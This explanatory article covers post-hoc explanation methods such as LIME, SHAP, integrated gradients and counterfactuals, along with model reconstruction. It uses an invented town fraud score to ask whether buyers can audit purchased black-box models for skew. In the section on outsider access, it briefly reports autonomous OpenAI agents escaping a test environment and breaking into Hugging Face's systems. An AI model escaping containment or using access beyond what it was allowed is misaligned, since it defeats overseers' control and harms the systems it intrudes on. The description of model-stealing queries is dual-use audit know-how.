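# Post-hoc explanation of black-box models and the problem of checking a system after it has been bought

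## Black-box models and how organisations come to buy them

A black-box model is a computer model whose inner workings its user cannot follow, because it is too complex, because its owner keeps it secret, or both. Lenders, hospitals, courts and public agencies use such models to score people and cases, and many buy them from vendors. Post-hoc explanation methods try to account for a model's behaviour after it has been trained, using a procedure separate from the model itself. A buyer who cannot understand a model directly may hope that such a method will explain it, and in particular show whether it is skewed, meaning that its outputs or mistakes differ systematically between groups of people.

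### What a trained model is

Programmers write the rules of ordinary software, but in machine learning a training algorithm infers them from examples. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) describes how this works for decisions about people. Each training example pairs a row of facts about one person (age, income and often dozens or hundreds more) with a label, such as whether that person repaid a loan. The algorithm learns a function f, the trained model, from many such pairs. For a new row x, the model returns y = f(x), which is either a yes or no or a risk score that somebody then uses to decide yes or no.

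Nobody wrote f down as a policy, so a buyer has no specification to check it against. Purchasing offices have been slow to adjust. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024), Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 employees who handle technology purchases or oversight in seven US cities. The cities' usual software review covered things like security, ease of use and fit with existing systems. Reviewers did not typically check whether the product worked at all, or whether it still worked on people unlike those in the training data, because reviewers of ordinary software assume it was programmed correctly. Five of the seven cities could not build AI themselves. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (2026) finds significant growth in federal AI contracts.

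### Complexity and secrecy

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin uses "black box" for a function that is too complicated for any human to comprehend, proprietary, or both. The typical example of a complicated model is the deep neural network, which passes its inputs through many layers of arithmetic. Her example of a proprietary model is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate the chance of a new arrest after release. COMPAS takes in more than 130 factors, but Rudin cites evidence that its formula is not complicated, and three rules about age and past crimes predict rearrest equally well.

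Outsiders can try to analyse a complicated model part by part if it is public, because they know which variables it uses and what form it takes. If a model is secret, they may not even be able to query it, however simple it is. Rudin adds that vendors have a reason to make a secret model more complicated than necessary, because somebody may reverse-engineer a very simple one.

Secrecy and complexity also have different remedies. A vendor can end secrecy by handing over the formula, and a contract can oblige it to do so. Handing over a neural network helps much less, because experts who inspect it still cannot say why, in general, a given input leads to a given output. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) calls this inference opacity. Post-hoc methods mainly address complexity, but they can also be used on secret models because, as Bordt and colleagues note, they do not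 require the vendor to disclose the model. They do need to be able to run the model, so a buyer must either have some access of its own or trust the results the vendor passes on.

Rudin would rather avoid the problem by choosing a model that people can read from the start. In Rudin's experience, such a model is often as accurate as a black box, or nearly so, when the data are tables of meaningful facts. But the vendor may lose its profit, and Rudin sees no clear business model for selling a model that consists of three transparent rules.

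### What an outsider can reach

An outsider who wants to examine a model may have any of these to work with:

- documents about it, such as technical descriptions, fact sheets and the vendor's own test results
- query access, which is the ability to send the model inputs and see its outputs
- its internals, above all the weights (the numbers that training has set) and the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer
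- the training data

Casper and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, call query access "black-box" and access to internals "white-box", and they group documents, code and data as "outside-the-box". *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds a grey-box level between black and white. It treats these three levels as cumulative, each including the one before, and keeps outside-the-box access separate. The kinds of access listed above therefore don't form a single scale. A regulator could hold the whole training set without having any access to the model. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), someone with the weights and source code typically does not get the training data.

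Access can also be divided more finely. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) starts with access to the prediction alone, then moves to the raw score behind it, and then to the hidden layers, from the outermost inward. A fraud model that returns only "investigate" reveals less than one that returns a score of 0.40.

A company that deploys another firm's model usually has partial access to it. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) says such a company has the logs, the instructions in force and the configuration, but not the weights or the training data. Logs of real cases build up only once the system is in use, so a buyer lacks even this level of access before it awards the contract. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) finds that developers are disclosing less about data and architecture as competition grows,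 although the makers of Llama 4, Qwen and DeepSeek publish some of these details.

Firms cite trade secrets and privacy as reasons for restricting access. The worry has some basis, as Goyal and colleagues point to research in which outsiders with only query access reverse-engineered characteristics of a model or extracted its training data. They also give a recent example of how limited access can be. Autonomous OpenAI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, spending six days at OpenAI's offices on seven agreed questions, and they could not query the main model involved.

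*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats query access as the minimum an audit needs, because it yields concrete evidence about the system being audited. Casper and colleagues hold that access to internals and outside-the-box material allows substantially more scrutiny. Both can be right, and how much access is enough seems to depend on the task. Goyal and colleagues found that more queries and computing power helped more than deeper access did when estimating the gap between two groups' average predictions. They worked with small classifiers on synthetic data with five inputs, so the result may not carry over to a commercial product. Still, it is encouraging for a small buyer, who can more easily ask for extra queries than for the model's weights.

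### The stages of a purchase

Most of what researchers know about buying AI comes from public bodies, which follow a fairly fixed order. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), by the GAO, which audits US federal agencies for Congress, divides a purchase into the periods before, during and after the contract award. Rubenstein's *Acquiring Ethical AI* (2021) uses a longer sequence, from acquisition planning to contract performance. For most purposes it is enough to distinguish planning, the call for bids, evaluation, award, use and renewal.

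During planning, the buyer works out what it needs and what could go wrong. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a memorandum from the White House budget office to federal agencies, requires agencies to form a team with varied expertise and judge early whether the system is likely to be "high-impact", for example by serving as the main basis for decisions about someone's rights or access to services. Where practical, agencies should seek demonstrations and tests in conditions close to real use.

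In the call for bids, the buyer then tells vendors what it wants. In The Regulatory Review's *Retooling the Acquisition Gateway for Responsible AI*, the legal scholar David Rubenstein points out that US federal agencies must judge bids solely on the criteria they stated in the call. An agency that did not ask for an explainable model, or for a test of unequal treatment, cannot award the contract on that basis.

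During evaluation, the buyer compares the bids. A purchasing specialist in one city showed Johnson and colleagues the process on screen. Ten employees give each vendor from 1 to 15 points on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications, then meet to pick three candidates for a live demonstration. A demonstration is weaker evidence than a test because the vendor can choose what to show. OMB's memorandum requires agencies to carry out tests "to the greatest extent practicable". GAO's summary of the memorandum lists testing before the award among the things agencies "are encouraged" to do, which suggests that the qualifier gives them considerable discretion.

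At the award, the buyer commits itself to a contract that sets the price and period and may also determine what the buyer can examine later. OMB requires terms that let an agency regularly test the system on its own data, which the vendor should not be able to see. The cities that Johnson and colleagues studied were in a weaker position because they had to sign before they could access systems behind the vendor's paywall. Several employees regretted the terms after harms surfaced. One city that struggled to reach its vendor discovered that its contract entitled it to five phone calls of support.

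A system is adopted when it starts being used for real decisions. This can happen well after the contract is awarded. A federal agency, for instance, needs a separate authorisation before it puts an AI system into operation. Once the system is in use, the buyer can monitor it if the contract allows. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports on a new clause for language models from the General Services Administration, the US government's central purchasing agency. The clause lets the government run automated assessments for bias and suspend use at any time. It also gives contractors seven days to report a material change that materially increases bias in the outputs.

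Contract renewal offers another chance to decide, but it may be years away. Some state contracts run for a decade or more, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026), and AI also enters government when agencies renew broader technology contracts that now include AI features.

Many purchases skip part of this process. City employees told Johnson and colleagues about tools that were free or too cheap to require a call for bids, and about "piggybacking" on a contract that another government had already negotiated. GAO describes maintenance-tracking software that came with a chatbot nobody had specified. Without a call for bids or a scored evaluation, there is no natural point at which to test the model.

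### After training and after purchase

"Post hoc" is Latin for "after this", and here "this" means the model's training, not its purchase. *Methods Overview*, a chapter of an online textbook on interpretable machine learning, defines post-hoc interpretability as using an interpretability method after the model is trained. Bordt and colleagues also speak of explaining the model after it has made a decision, because the methods they study take one input and the model's output for it and try to explain that output. An invented application produces an output just as a real one does, so under either description a buyer could use these methods before awarding the contract.

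The vendor of an off-the-shelf product has normally trained the model, f, before it answers the call for bids, so a buyer with query access could run a post-hoc tool on f during the evaluation. The obstacles are practical, such as the paywalls that the cities met or the shortage of data scientists and other experts that officials at all five agencies in GAO's review reported.

There are exceptions. The Department of Veterans Affairs awarded a contract to develop a system that finds signs of suicidal thinking in veterans' survey responses. When a buyer commissions a model this way, there may be nothing to explain until well after the award. Vendors also keep updating their products, and an explanation from the evaluation stage covers only the version evaluated. Any explanation of an updated version comes after both training and purchase.

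### An invented example

Suppose a vendor offers a town a model that scores benefit claims for risk of fraud. It has two yes/no inputs. L is 1 if the claimant has handed in forms late and 0 if not; D is 1 if the claimant lives in the town's North district and 0 if not. The score is

score = 0.10 + 0.20L + 0.30D + 0.20LD

and the town would investigate any claim that scores 0.35 or above. Every claim starts at 0.10. Late forms add 0.20 and residence in the North adds 0.30. The last term adds another 0.20 only when both are true, so late forms raise the score by 0.20 outside the North and by 0.40 inside it.

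| Late forms (L) | North district (D) | Score | Investigation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 | No |
| 1 | 0 | 0.30 | No |
| 0 | 1 | 0.40 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 | Yes |

The town sees the scores but not the formula. The model is a black box only because the formula is secret, since the formula itself is simple. Rudin regards COMPAS the same way. A real product would have far more inputs, but with only two, anyone can check the arithmetic by hand.

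Someone with the formula would see that the town will investigate every claim from the North and none from anywhere else. A late form changes a claim's score but never the decision. Whether this makes the model biased against an ethnic group, for example, depends on facts outside the formula, starting with who lives in the North.

The town has not signed yet. Can it use post-hoc tools to detect skew in a model like this one before deciding whether to buy?

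## How attribution methods divide a decision among its inputs

The town can start with a single claim, from someone who lives in the North and handed in forms late (L = 1, D = 1). The claim scores 0.80, and the town can ask how much of that comes from the late forms and how much from the address. A feature attribution divides a model's output among its inputs in this way, assigning one number to each input.

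The inputs' shares only make sense relative to a reference case, which much of the literature calls the baseline. Here it is a claimant who has no late forms and lives outside the North (L = 0, D = 0), whose score is 0.10. That leaves a difference of 0.70 to divide, and a different reference case would give different shares.

Someone who has the formula can do most of the division easily. Only the 0.20 from the last term, 0.20LD, is hard to assign, because it depends on both L and D. An attribution method needs a rule for splitting such shared amounts, and it also has to work for people who have never seen the formula.

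Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that six existing methods produce explanations of the same form:

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φₙzₙ

Each z is 1 if the input keeps its actual value and 0 if the method treats it as missing. The starting value is φ₀, and φᵢ is the share of input i. The methods differ in how they calculate the shares.

### LIME

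A model that is too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply around one case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, built LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) on this idea. LIME fits a surrogate model, meaning a simpler model that imitates the black box, to variants of the case in question. The procedure is as follows:

1. Describe the case by features that a person can understand, such as the words in an email or the patches of an image.
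2. Create variants by switching off some of the features at random.
3. Run each variant through the black box and record the output.
4. Give each variant a weight that depends on how close it is to the original case.
5. Fit a linear model with only a few features to the weighted results. Its coefficients are the explanation.

In symbols, LIME looks for the function g that minimises

Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

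where the sum runs over the variants, f(z) is the output of the black box and g(z) that of the surrogate. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, which in the paper is a cap on the number of features. The weight is π(z) = exp(−d²/σ²), where d is the distance between the variant and the original case and σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance.

LIME needs only query access to a model, but it needs many queries. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 variants of the input to explain one prediction of a model made of 1,000 decision trees, which took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction of Google's Inception image network took about ten minutes.

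The town's model has only four possible inputs, so there is no need to sample. If all four count equally, the best linear fit is

0.05 + 0.30L + 0.40D

This gives late forms 0.30 and the North 0.40, so each input receives half of the shared 0.20. The surrogate predicts 0.75 for the claimant where the model gives 0.80, and its other three predictions are also off by 0.05. The error would matter in practice for a claimant with late forms who lives outside the North. The model gives 0.30, which is too low for an investigation, but the surrogate gives 0.35, which is just enough for one.

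LIME proper would give more weight to cases near the claimant. Suppose the weight halves with each input that changes: 1 for the claimant, ½ for the two cases that differ in one input, and ¼ for the reference case. The coefficients then rise to about 0.33 and 0.43 and no longer add up to 0.70. Nothing in the method makes one set of weights correct. Lundberg and Lee describe LIME's choices of weights and penalty as heuristic, and show that as a result the surrogate may not match the model's output even for the case it is meant to explain.

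So LIME guarantees little beyond the best available fit to the variants it sampled. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model is highly non-linear even near the case, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest measuring how well the surrogate fits the variants and showing the user the result. Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024) explain in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* that, for tabular data, LIME by default sorts a numerical input such as income into four bands, so its coefficient describes belonging to a band, not the effect of earning slightly more.

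LIME can still expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it was right on 94% of the messages held back for testing. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. In another experiment, non-experts used LIME to pick which of two classifiers would do better on new data, which is close to what a buyer does when it compares bids. But the flaw in the message classifier was easy to recognise because "Posting" obviously has nothing to do with religion, and the use of a district in a fraud score would not look absurd in the same way.

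### Shapley values and SHAP

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing a group's earnings among its members. Suppose the members join one at a time, and each is credited with the amount they add to the group's earnings when they join. A member's Shapley value is their average credit over all possible orders of joining.

With inputs in place of members, the town's claimant has two orders to average:

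- If late forms come first, the score rises from 0.10 to 0.30, so L gets 0.20. Adding the North then raises it to 0.80, so D gets 0.50.
- If the North comes first, the score rises from 0.10 to 0.40, so D gets 0.30. Adding late forms then raises it to 0.80, so L gets 0.40.

The averages are 0.30 for L and 0.40 for D, which sum to exactly 0.70. For any number of inputs n, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

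The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out input i. The term v(S) is the score when the inputs in S take their actual values and the others keep their reference values. The second bracket is therefore the change in score from adding i to S. The fraction is the proportion of input orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With two inputs, it is always ½.

The result applies to one person at a time. These are the Shapley values for every possible claimant, all measured against the same reference case:

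| Late forms (L) | North district (D) | Score | Share of L | Share of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

A late form accounts for 0.20 of one claimant's score and 0.30 of another's, so a buyer could not learn from a single claim how important late forms are to the model in general.

Lundberg and Lee's method, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), uses Shapley values because they have three properties:

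- Local accuracy: the starting value and the shares add up to the model's output, as in 0.10 + 0.30 + 0.40 = 0.80.
- Missingness: an input that is missing gets a share of zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that an input adds at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its share cannot fall. If the vendor raised the last term of the formula from 0.20LD to 0.30LD, for example, the share of late forms would go up from 0.30 to 0.35.

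They proved that, among explanations of the additive form above, only Shapley values have all three. This is a much stronger guarantee than LIME's, but it applies only once someone has decided what it means for an input to be missing. In the town's example, a missing input takes its value from one reference case. Lundberg and Lee instead start from the model's average output over the data and, for each set of known inputs, use the expected output given those inputs. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, regard the definition of a missing input as often the most consequential choice in a Shapley-based method. Different definitions can produce different Shapley values for the same model and the same person, all correctly calculated.

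### Shapley values for larger models

The exact calculation needs v(S) for every subset of the inputs, and n inputs have 2ⁿ subsets. Two inputs have four subsets, one for each row of the table. Twenty inputs have just over a million, and Sarpong and Commey consider the exact calculation generally infeasible beyond twenty inputs. A model with 130 inputs, roughly as many as COMPAS takes in, has more than 10³⁹ subsets. Calculating a single v(S) may also require averaging many model outputs.

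One way out is to draw a sample of the possible orders and average over those. Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP uses regression instead. It works much like LIME, except that it replaces the heuristic weights with

π(z) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, k) × k × (n − k) ]

where k is the number of inputs that are switched on and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k inputs out of n. The weight is infinite when k is 0 or n. In practice this means that the surrogate has to match the model exactly for the reference case and for the person in question.

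The town's four cases show the difference from LIME. KernelSHAP requires the surrogate to give 0.10 for the reference case and 0.80 for the claimant, and it gives the two mixed cases a weight of ½ each. The best fit under these conditions is

0.10 + 0.30L + 0.40D

The coefficients are the Shapley values. A linear function still can't reproduce the model, so the surrogate is now wrong in the mixed cases, where it gives 0.40 instead of 0.30 and 0.50 instead of 0.40. With more inputs, KernelSHAP estimates the Shapley values from a sample of the subsets. Like LIME, it needs only query access.

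In its usual form, KernelSHAP also assumes that the inputs are statistically independent. To remove an input, it fills in values from reference data without regard to the inputs that remain. Suppose half of all claimants live in the North, but four in five of those with late forms do. To estimate the score of a claimant when only the late forms are known, KernelSHAP weights the two districts equally and gets 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.55. Weighting the districts by where claimants with late forms live gives 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.80 = 0.70, but this second calculation credits late forms with some of the effect of the address.

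Researchers disagree about whether an attribution method should break the links between inputs or keep them. Sarpong and Commey describe one camp, which wants to break them because it thinks keeping them confuses association with causation. The other camp objects that breaking them means running the model on combinations that never occur in real data, such as a 22-year-old with 30 years of employment. Breaking the links seems better for a buyer who wants to know what the formula does with an address, since that question is about the model and not about who tends to hand in forms late. A lender predicting how its customers will score might reasonably prefer to keep them.

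Lundberg and Lee mention that filling in each missing input with its average value takes less computation. This gives the right expected output only if the model is also linear, and models that need explaining are usually not linear.

For models built from many decision trees, *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) describes a much faster algorithm, TreeSHAP. It goes down each tree once and tracks the proportion of all subsets that would end up at each leaf, so it never has to list the subsets. The running time grows with the product of the number of trees, the number of leaves per tree and the square of the depth. A thousand trees with 64 leaves each and a depth of six take about 2.3 million basic steps, however many inputs there are.

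TreeSHAP calculates exact attributions for a given definition of a missing input. It can either fill in missing inputs from reference data, which breaks the links between inputs, or estimate them from how the training cases split at each branch. According to Sarpong and Commey, the two versions give different attributions whenever inputs are correlated. TreeSHAP also requires access to the trees, so a buyer can use it only if the vendor hands over the model or runs the tool for the buyer.

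### Integrated gradients

A gradient measures how fast the output changes when one input changes slightly. Gradients are easy to compute in deep networks, so an obvious way to attribute a prediction is to take the gradient for each input at the case in question. But these gradients may not add up to the amount being explained. In the town's formula, if L and D could take any value between 0 and 1, the gradients at the claimant would be 0.20 + 0.20D = 0.40 for late forms and 0.30 + 0.20L = 0.50 for the North. They add up to 0.90, but there is only 0.70 to explain.

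Gradients can also understate an input's effect. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although the increase in x caused the whole rise in the output.

Their method, integrated gradients, avoids both problems by following a straight line from the reference case x′ to the case x and adding up the gradients along the way:

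IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The variable α runs from 0 at the reference case to 1 at the actual case. For the town's claimant, L and D both equal α at every point on the line. The gradient for late forms is 0.20 + 0.20α, which integrates to 0.30. The gradient for the North is 0.30 + 0.20α, which integrates to 0.40. These shares equal the Shapley values.

A computer approximates the integral by a sum over small steps. With 20 steps, the paper's formula gives 0.305 and 0.405 here, a total of 0.71. Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the result within 5%. They advise developers to check that the shares add up to the difference in output, and to use more steps if not.

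In practice the method needs access to the model's internals, because software computes the gradients by working back through the network's weights. It also needs a model whose output changes smoothly. The output of a decision tree jumps from one value to another and is flat in between, so its gradients aren't useful. Even the town's model fits awkwardly, because the line passes through L = 0.5, a value no claim can have.

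Sundararajan and colleagues looked for mathematical guarantees because none of the experimental tests they considered could show whether a strange attribution came from a faulty method or from strange behavior in the model itself. They listed properties, or axioms, that any good method should have. The shares should sum to the difference in output between the case and the reference case, a property they call completeness. An input that the model does not depend on should get zero. Two networks that compute the same function should get the same attributions, even if they are built differently. Integrated gradients has all of these properties.

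The paper also claimed that integrated gradients is the unique method of its kind, but other researchers later found counterexamples. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, repaired the theory with four sets of axioms, each of which singles out integrated gradients within a class of methods. The practical properties above never depended on uniqueness, but a vendor should not present the method as the only mathematically acceptable one.

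Shapley values satisfy axioms very similar to those of integrated gradients, but the two methods can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that returns the smaller of two inputs, with a reference case of (0, 0) and an actual case of (1, 3). Integrated gradients assigns the whole change to the first input, because the first input sets the minimum all along the line between the two cases. Shapley values give each input half, because neither can raise the minimum without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective". The methods agree in the town's example because both split a simple product such as 0.20LD evenly.

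Developers have used integrated gradients to find real faults in models. In a model that sorts questions by the type of answer they call for, the attributions showed that the name "charles" pushed the model towards a yes/no answer. In a chemistry model, Sundararajan and colleagues noticed that atoms with different neighbours received identical attributions, and traced this to a flaw in the network's design. In both cases, the developers had access to the model's internals and could investigate further.

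### What the shares leave out

A competing vendor might offer the town a model with the formula 0.10 + 0.30L + 0.40D. This model would also give the claimant with late forms in the North a score of 0.80, again with attributions of 0.30 and 0.40. But it would give people outside the North who hand in forms late a score of 0.40 and flag them for investigation, which the first vendor's model would not do. The town could not distinguish the two models using only this claimant's attribution.

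The shares hide the difference because they merge each input's own effect with its part of the shared effect. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address interactions between inputs. Other methods do, including the Shapley-Taylor index described by Sarpong and Commey, which can report joint effects separately. For the town's claimant, the index would give 0.20 for late forms, 0.30 for the North and 0.20 for the combination, which is enough to distinguish the two models. The drawback is a longer explanation, since a model with 130 inputs has 8,385 pairs.

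Everything so far has divided up the score, but claimants care whether the town investigates them. When the output is the decision, with 1 for an investigation and 0 for none, the Shapley values become 0 for late forms and 1 for the North. A linear fit to the four decisions gives the same answer without any error. Integrated gradients doesn't help here because the decision jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold and has a gradient of zero everywhere else.

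Both attributions are correct. The one for the score suggests that late forms matter almost as much as the address, while the one for the decision shows that they don't matter at all. A town that receives an attribution from a vendor has to know whether the vendor divided up the score or the decision.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation concerns the decision directly. It identifies the smallest change to the inputs that would have led to a different decision. For a case x, the task is to find the x* that

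minimises distance(x, x*), subject to decision(x*) ≠ decision(x)

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed counterfactual explanations for people affected by automated decisions. They discuss using them to understand a decision, contest it and change future ones.

The search takes a few queries for the town's claimant. If the forms had been on time, the score would have been 0.40 and the town would still have investigated. If the claimant had lived outside the North, the score would have been 0.30 and the town would not have investigated. Changing both would also have avoided an investigation, but that is a larger change. So the counterfactual explanation is "The town would not have investigated your claim if you had lived outside the North."

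This does little to help someone avoid an investigation next time unless they can move house. It is far more useful for contesting the decision, because it shows that the address alone made the difference. The score attribution obscured this, so the town also learns something from the one claim.

Counterfactual explanations need only query access, and anyone with that access can check one by running the changed case through the model. They contain less information than an attribution because they give no weights for the inputs and cover only a change just large enough to alter the decision. The smallest change is also harder to define in larger models. If all the inputs are yes/no, one can count how many differ, but to compare a £1,000 rise in income with a change of address, somebody has to choose a common scale, and a different scale may produce a different explanation.

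### Methods in current use

Apart from the much older Shapley rule, these methods are between nine and ten years old, and they remain the standard ones. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) surveys more than 300 publications and lists SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients and counterfactual explanations among the influential methods. It also lists Grad-CAM, which highlights the image regions that influenced a network, and Anchors, a later method by LIME's creators that produces if-then rules. According to Sarpong and Commey, the usual choice among the Shapley methods is TreeSHAP for tree-based models, GradientSHAP (which averages integrated gradients over many reference cases) for neural networks and other smooth models, and KernelSHAP for everything else. A buyer who can only query the model would therefore use KernelSHAP.

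*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, presents SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations as the post-hoc techniques regulators should know. As evidence of which methods financial firms use, it cites *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. The most widely used methods among the firms surveyed were SHAP and feature importance, a broader label for rankings of how much each input matters. Half of the respondents said they only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from third parties.

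Regulators have started to include these tools in their guidance. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that in 2025 the International Association of Insurance Supervisors suggested that insurers could allow a complex model only if they also use a tool such as Shapley values or LIME, though it recognised the tools' limitations. Its guidance includes a sample explanation for customers, in which driving history has a 40% impact on the premium, vehicle type 30% and location 20%.

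The same format would work badly for the town. Its letter to the claimant would attribute 43% of the increase in the score to late forms and 57% to the address. A reasonable person would conclude that handing in the forms on time might prevent an investigation, but it would not. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think a counterfactual statement may suit customers better, such as telling an applicant that the bank would have approved the mortgage if their average debt had been 15% lower.

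Trained researchers misread attributions too. Ragodos and colleagues reviewed more than 700 business papers that cited SHAP or LIME and found 150 that had used one of them. In 42% of those 150, the researchers used an explanation of a model to draw conclusions about the world, such as what makes hotel guests satisfied. An attribution alone cannot support such conclusions, because the model may have learned the wrong pattern. If the town's vendor reports that living in the North adds 0.40 to a claimant's fraud score, that describes the vendor's formula but doesn't show whether people in the North commit more fraud.

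## Reconstructing a model from its answers, its data or its documents

An attribution covers one claim at a time, so the town would need many of them to learn how the vendor's model treats claimants in general. The town could instead try to make a reconstruction, which is an exact or approximate copy built from the model's answers, its training data or documents about it. Anyone with a good copy can read its formula and run any number of invented cases through it without further help from the vendor.

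### Fitting a copy to the model's answers

LIME fits a simple surrogate to a model's behaviour around one case. One can also fit a surrogate to a whole model by collecting many cases, along with the scores the black box gave them, and training a readable model to predict those scores. Computer scientists call this distillation, and first used it to turn large, slow models into smaller, faster ones.

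Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017), in *Distill-and-Compare*, adapted distillation for auditors who cannot query the model. Their auditor has only a table of people, with some facts about each person, the score the person received and what happened later. From this table they train two models. The mimic model predicts the black box's score, and the outcome model predicts what really happened. The mimic model minimises the average squared error

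(1/T) × Σ [S(x) − Ŝ(x)]²

where T is the number of people, S(x) the black box's score for a person and Ŝ(x) the mimic's. Both models have the same readable form:

h₀ + Σ hᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ hᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Each hᵢ is the effect of one input and each hᵢⱼ is the joint effect of a pair. The town's formula fits this form exactly, with 0.20LD as the joint effect. Because both models are sums, the auditor can subtract one from the other term by term. If the North district had a large effect in the mimic and none in the outcome model, the vendor's score would be penalising an address that doesn't predict fraud.

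Tan and colleagues first tried the method where they knew the answer. Other researchers had proposed a simple rule for judging whether someone stopped by New York police has a weapon. It gives 3 points for a suspicious object, 1 for sights or sounds of criminal activity and 1 for a bulge in the clothing. The mimic model recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1 from 126,457 scored stops with 40 features, and gave every other feature a weight of zero. The Chicago police had released data with 16 features and said that their risk score used only 8 of them. The mimic model gave weight to those 8 and none to the others, which included race and sex.

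COMPAS was much harder to copy. No type of mimic model got its typical error much below 2 points on the ten-point scale. Adding 3,000 people to the training data reduced the error only from 2.0 to 1.98, so the data probably lacked inputs that COMPAS uses. Tan and colleagues test for this by checking whether the mimic model and the outcome model make their largest errors on the same people, which should tend to happen if a missing input affects both the score and the real outcome. The two sets of errors were weakly correlated for COMPAS, at 0.10 to 0.13, but the correlation was close to zero for the other three scores they studied.

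An auditor with query access can choose which cases to score, and the work now takes little time. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), a language model built surrogates of medical risk models by querying them, in a median time of 16 minutes. Its copies differed from the originals by an average of 0.126 in log-odds, or about three percentage points when the risk is near 50%. A human analyst's copies differed by 0.186. For two of the models, both neural networks, access to the weights barely helped. The average R² (the proportion of the variation in the original's outputs that the copy reproduces) was 0.951 with the weights and 0.947 with queries alone.

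### Solving for the parameters

An auditor who knows what form the model takes may be able to recover it exactly. A linear model with n inputs is

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

A linear model with n inputs has n + 1 unknowns, which are the n weights and the constant b. Each query gives one equation, so n queries always leave more than one solution. With n + 1 queries there is exactly one, as long as none of the equations follows from the others. The simplest method is to set every input to 0, which returns b, and then to set one input at a time to 1, with the rest at 0, which returns b + wᵢ.

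*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) describes an attack on logistic regression, a common type of model that passes a linear sum through an S-shaped curve to produce a probability. Reversing the curve turns each probability back into a linear equation. The attack recovered every logistic regression model in the experiments, with 41 queries on average and 113 at most. Those queries would have cost less than ten cents on Google's prediction service at the time.

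If the town assumed that its vendor's model was linear, it would send three queries. The scores of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.40 would give 0.10 + 0.20L + 0.30D. This formula predicts 0.60 for a claimant with late forms in the North, but the model returns 0.80, so the form must be wrong. The general formula for two yes/no inputs is a + bL + cD + dLD. It has four unknowns and needs four queries:

- L = 0, D = 0: a = 0.10
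- L = 1, D = 0: a + b = 0.30, so b = 0.20
- L = 0, D = 1: a + c = 0.40, so c = 0.30
- L = 1, D = 1: a + b + c + d = 0.80, so d = 0.20

The town now has the vendor's formula. The four queries also cover every possible claimant, so the copy cannot be wrong about any of them.

This doesn't scale to many inputs. With 130 yes/no inputs, a linear model takes 131 queries to reconstruct, a model with a joint effect for every pair takes 8,516, and a model that allows every combination takes 2¹³⁰. The auditor therefore has to assume a simpler form and then test the copy on cases not used to build it, just as the town needed the fourth query to discover its mistake.

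Neural networks also need many more queries. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models*, a copy of a small network with 2,225 parameters agreed with the original on 99.96% of realistic cases after 11,125 queries.

Solving the equations above also requires the score itself. If the vendor's system returned only the decision, the town would not find out that late forms affect the score. Vendors have a reason to limit what their systems return and to forbid this kind of querying in their contracts, because a customer who can recover the formula no longer needs to pay for the product.

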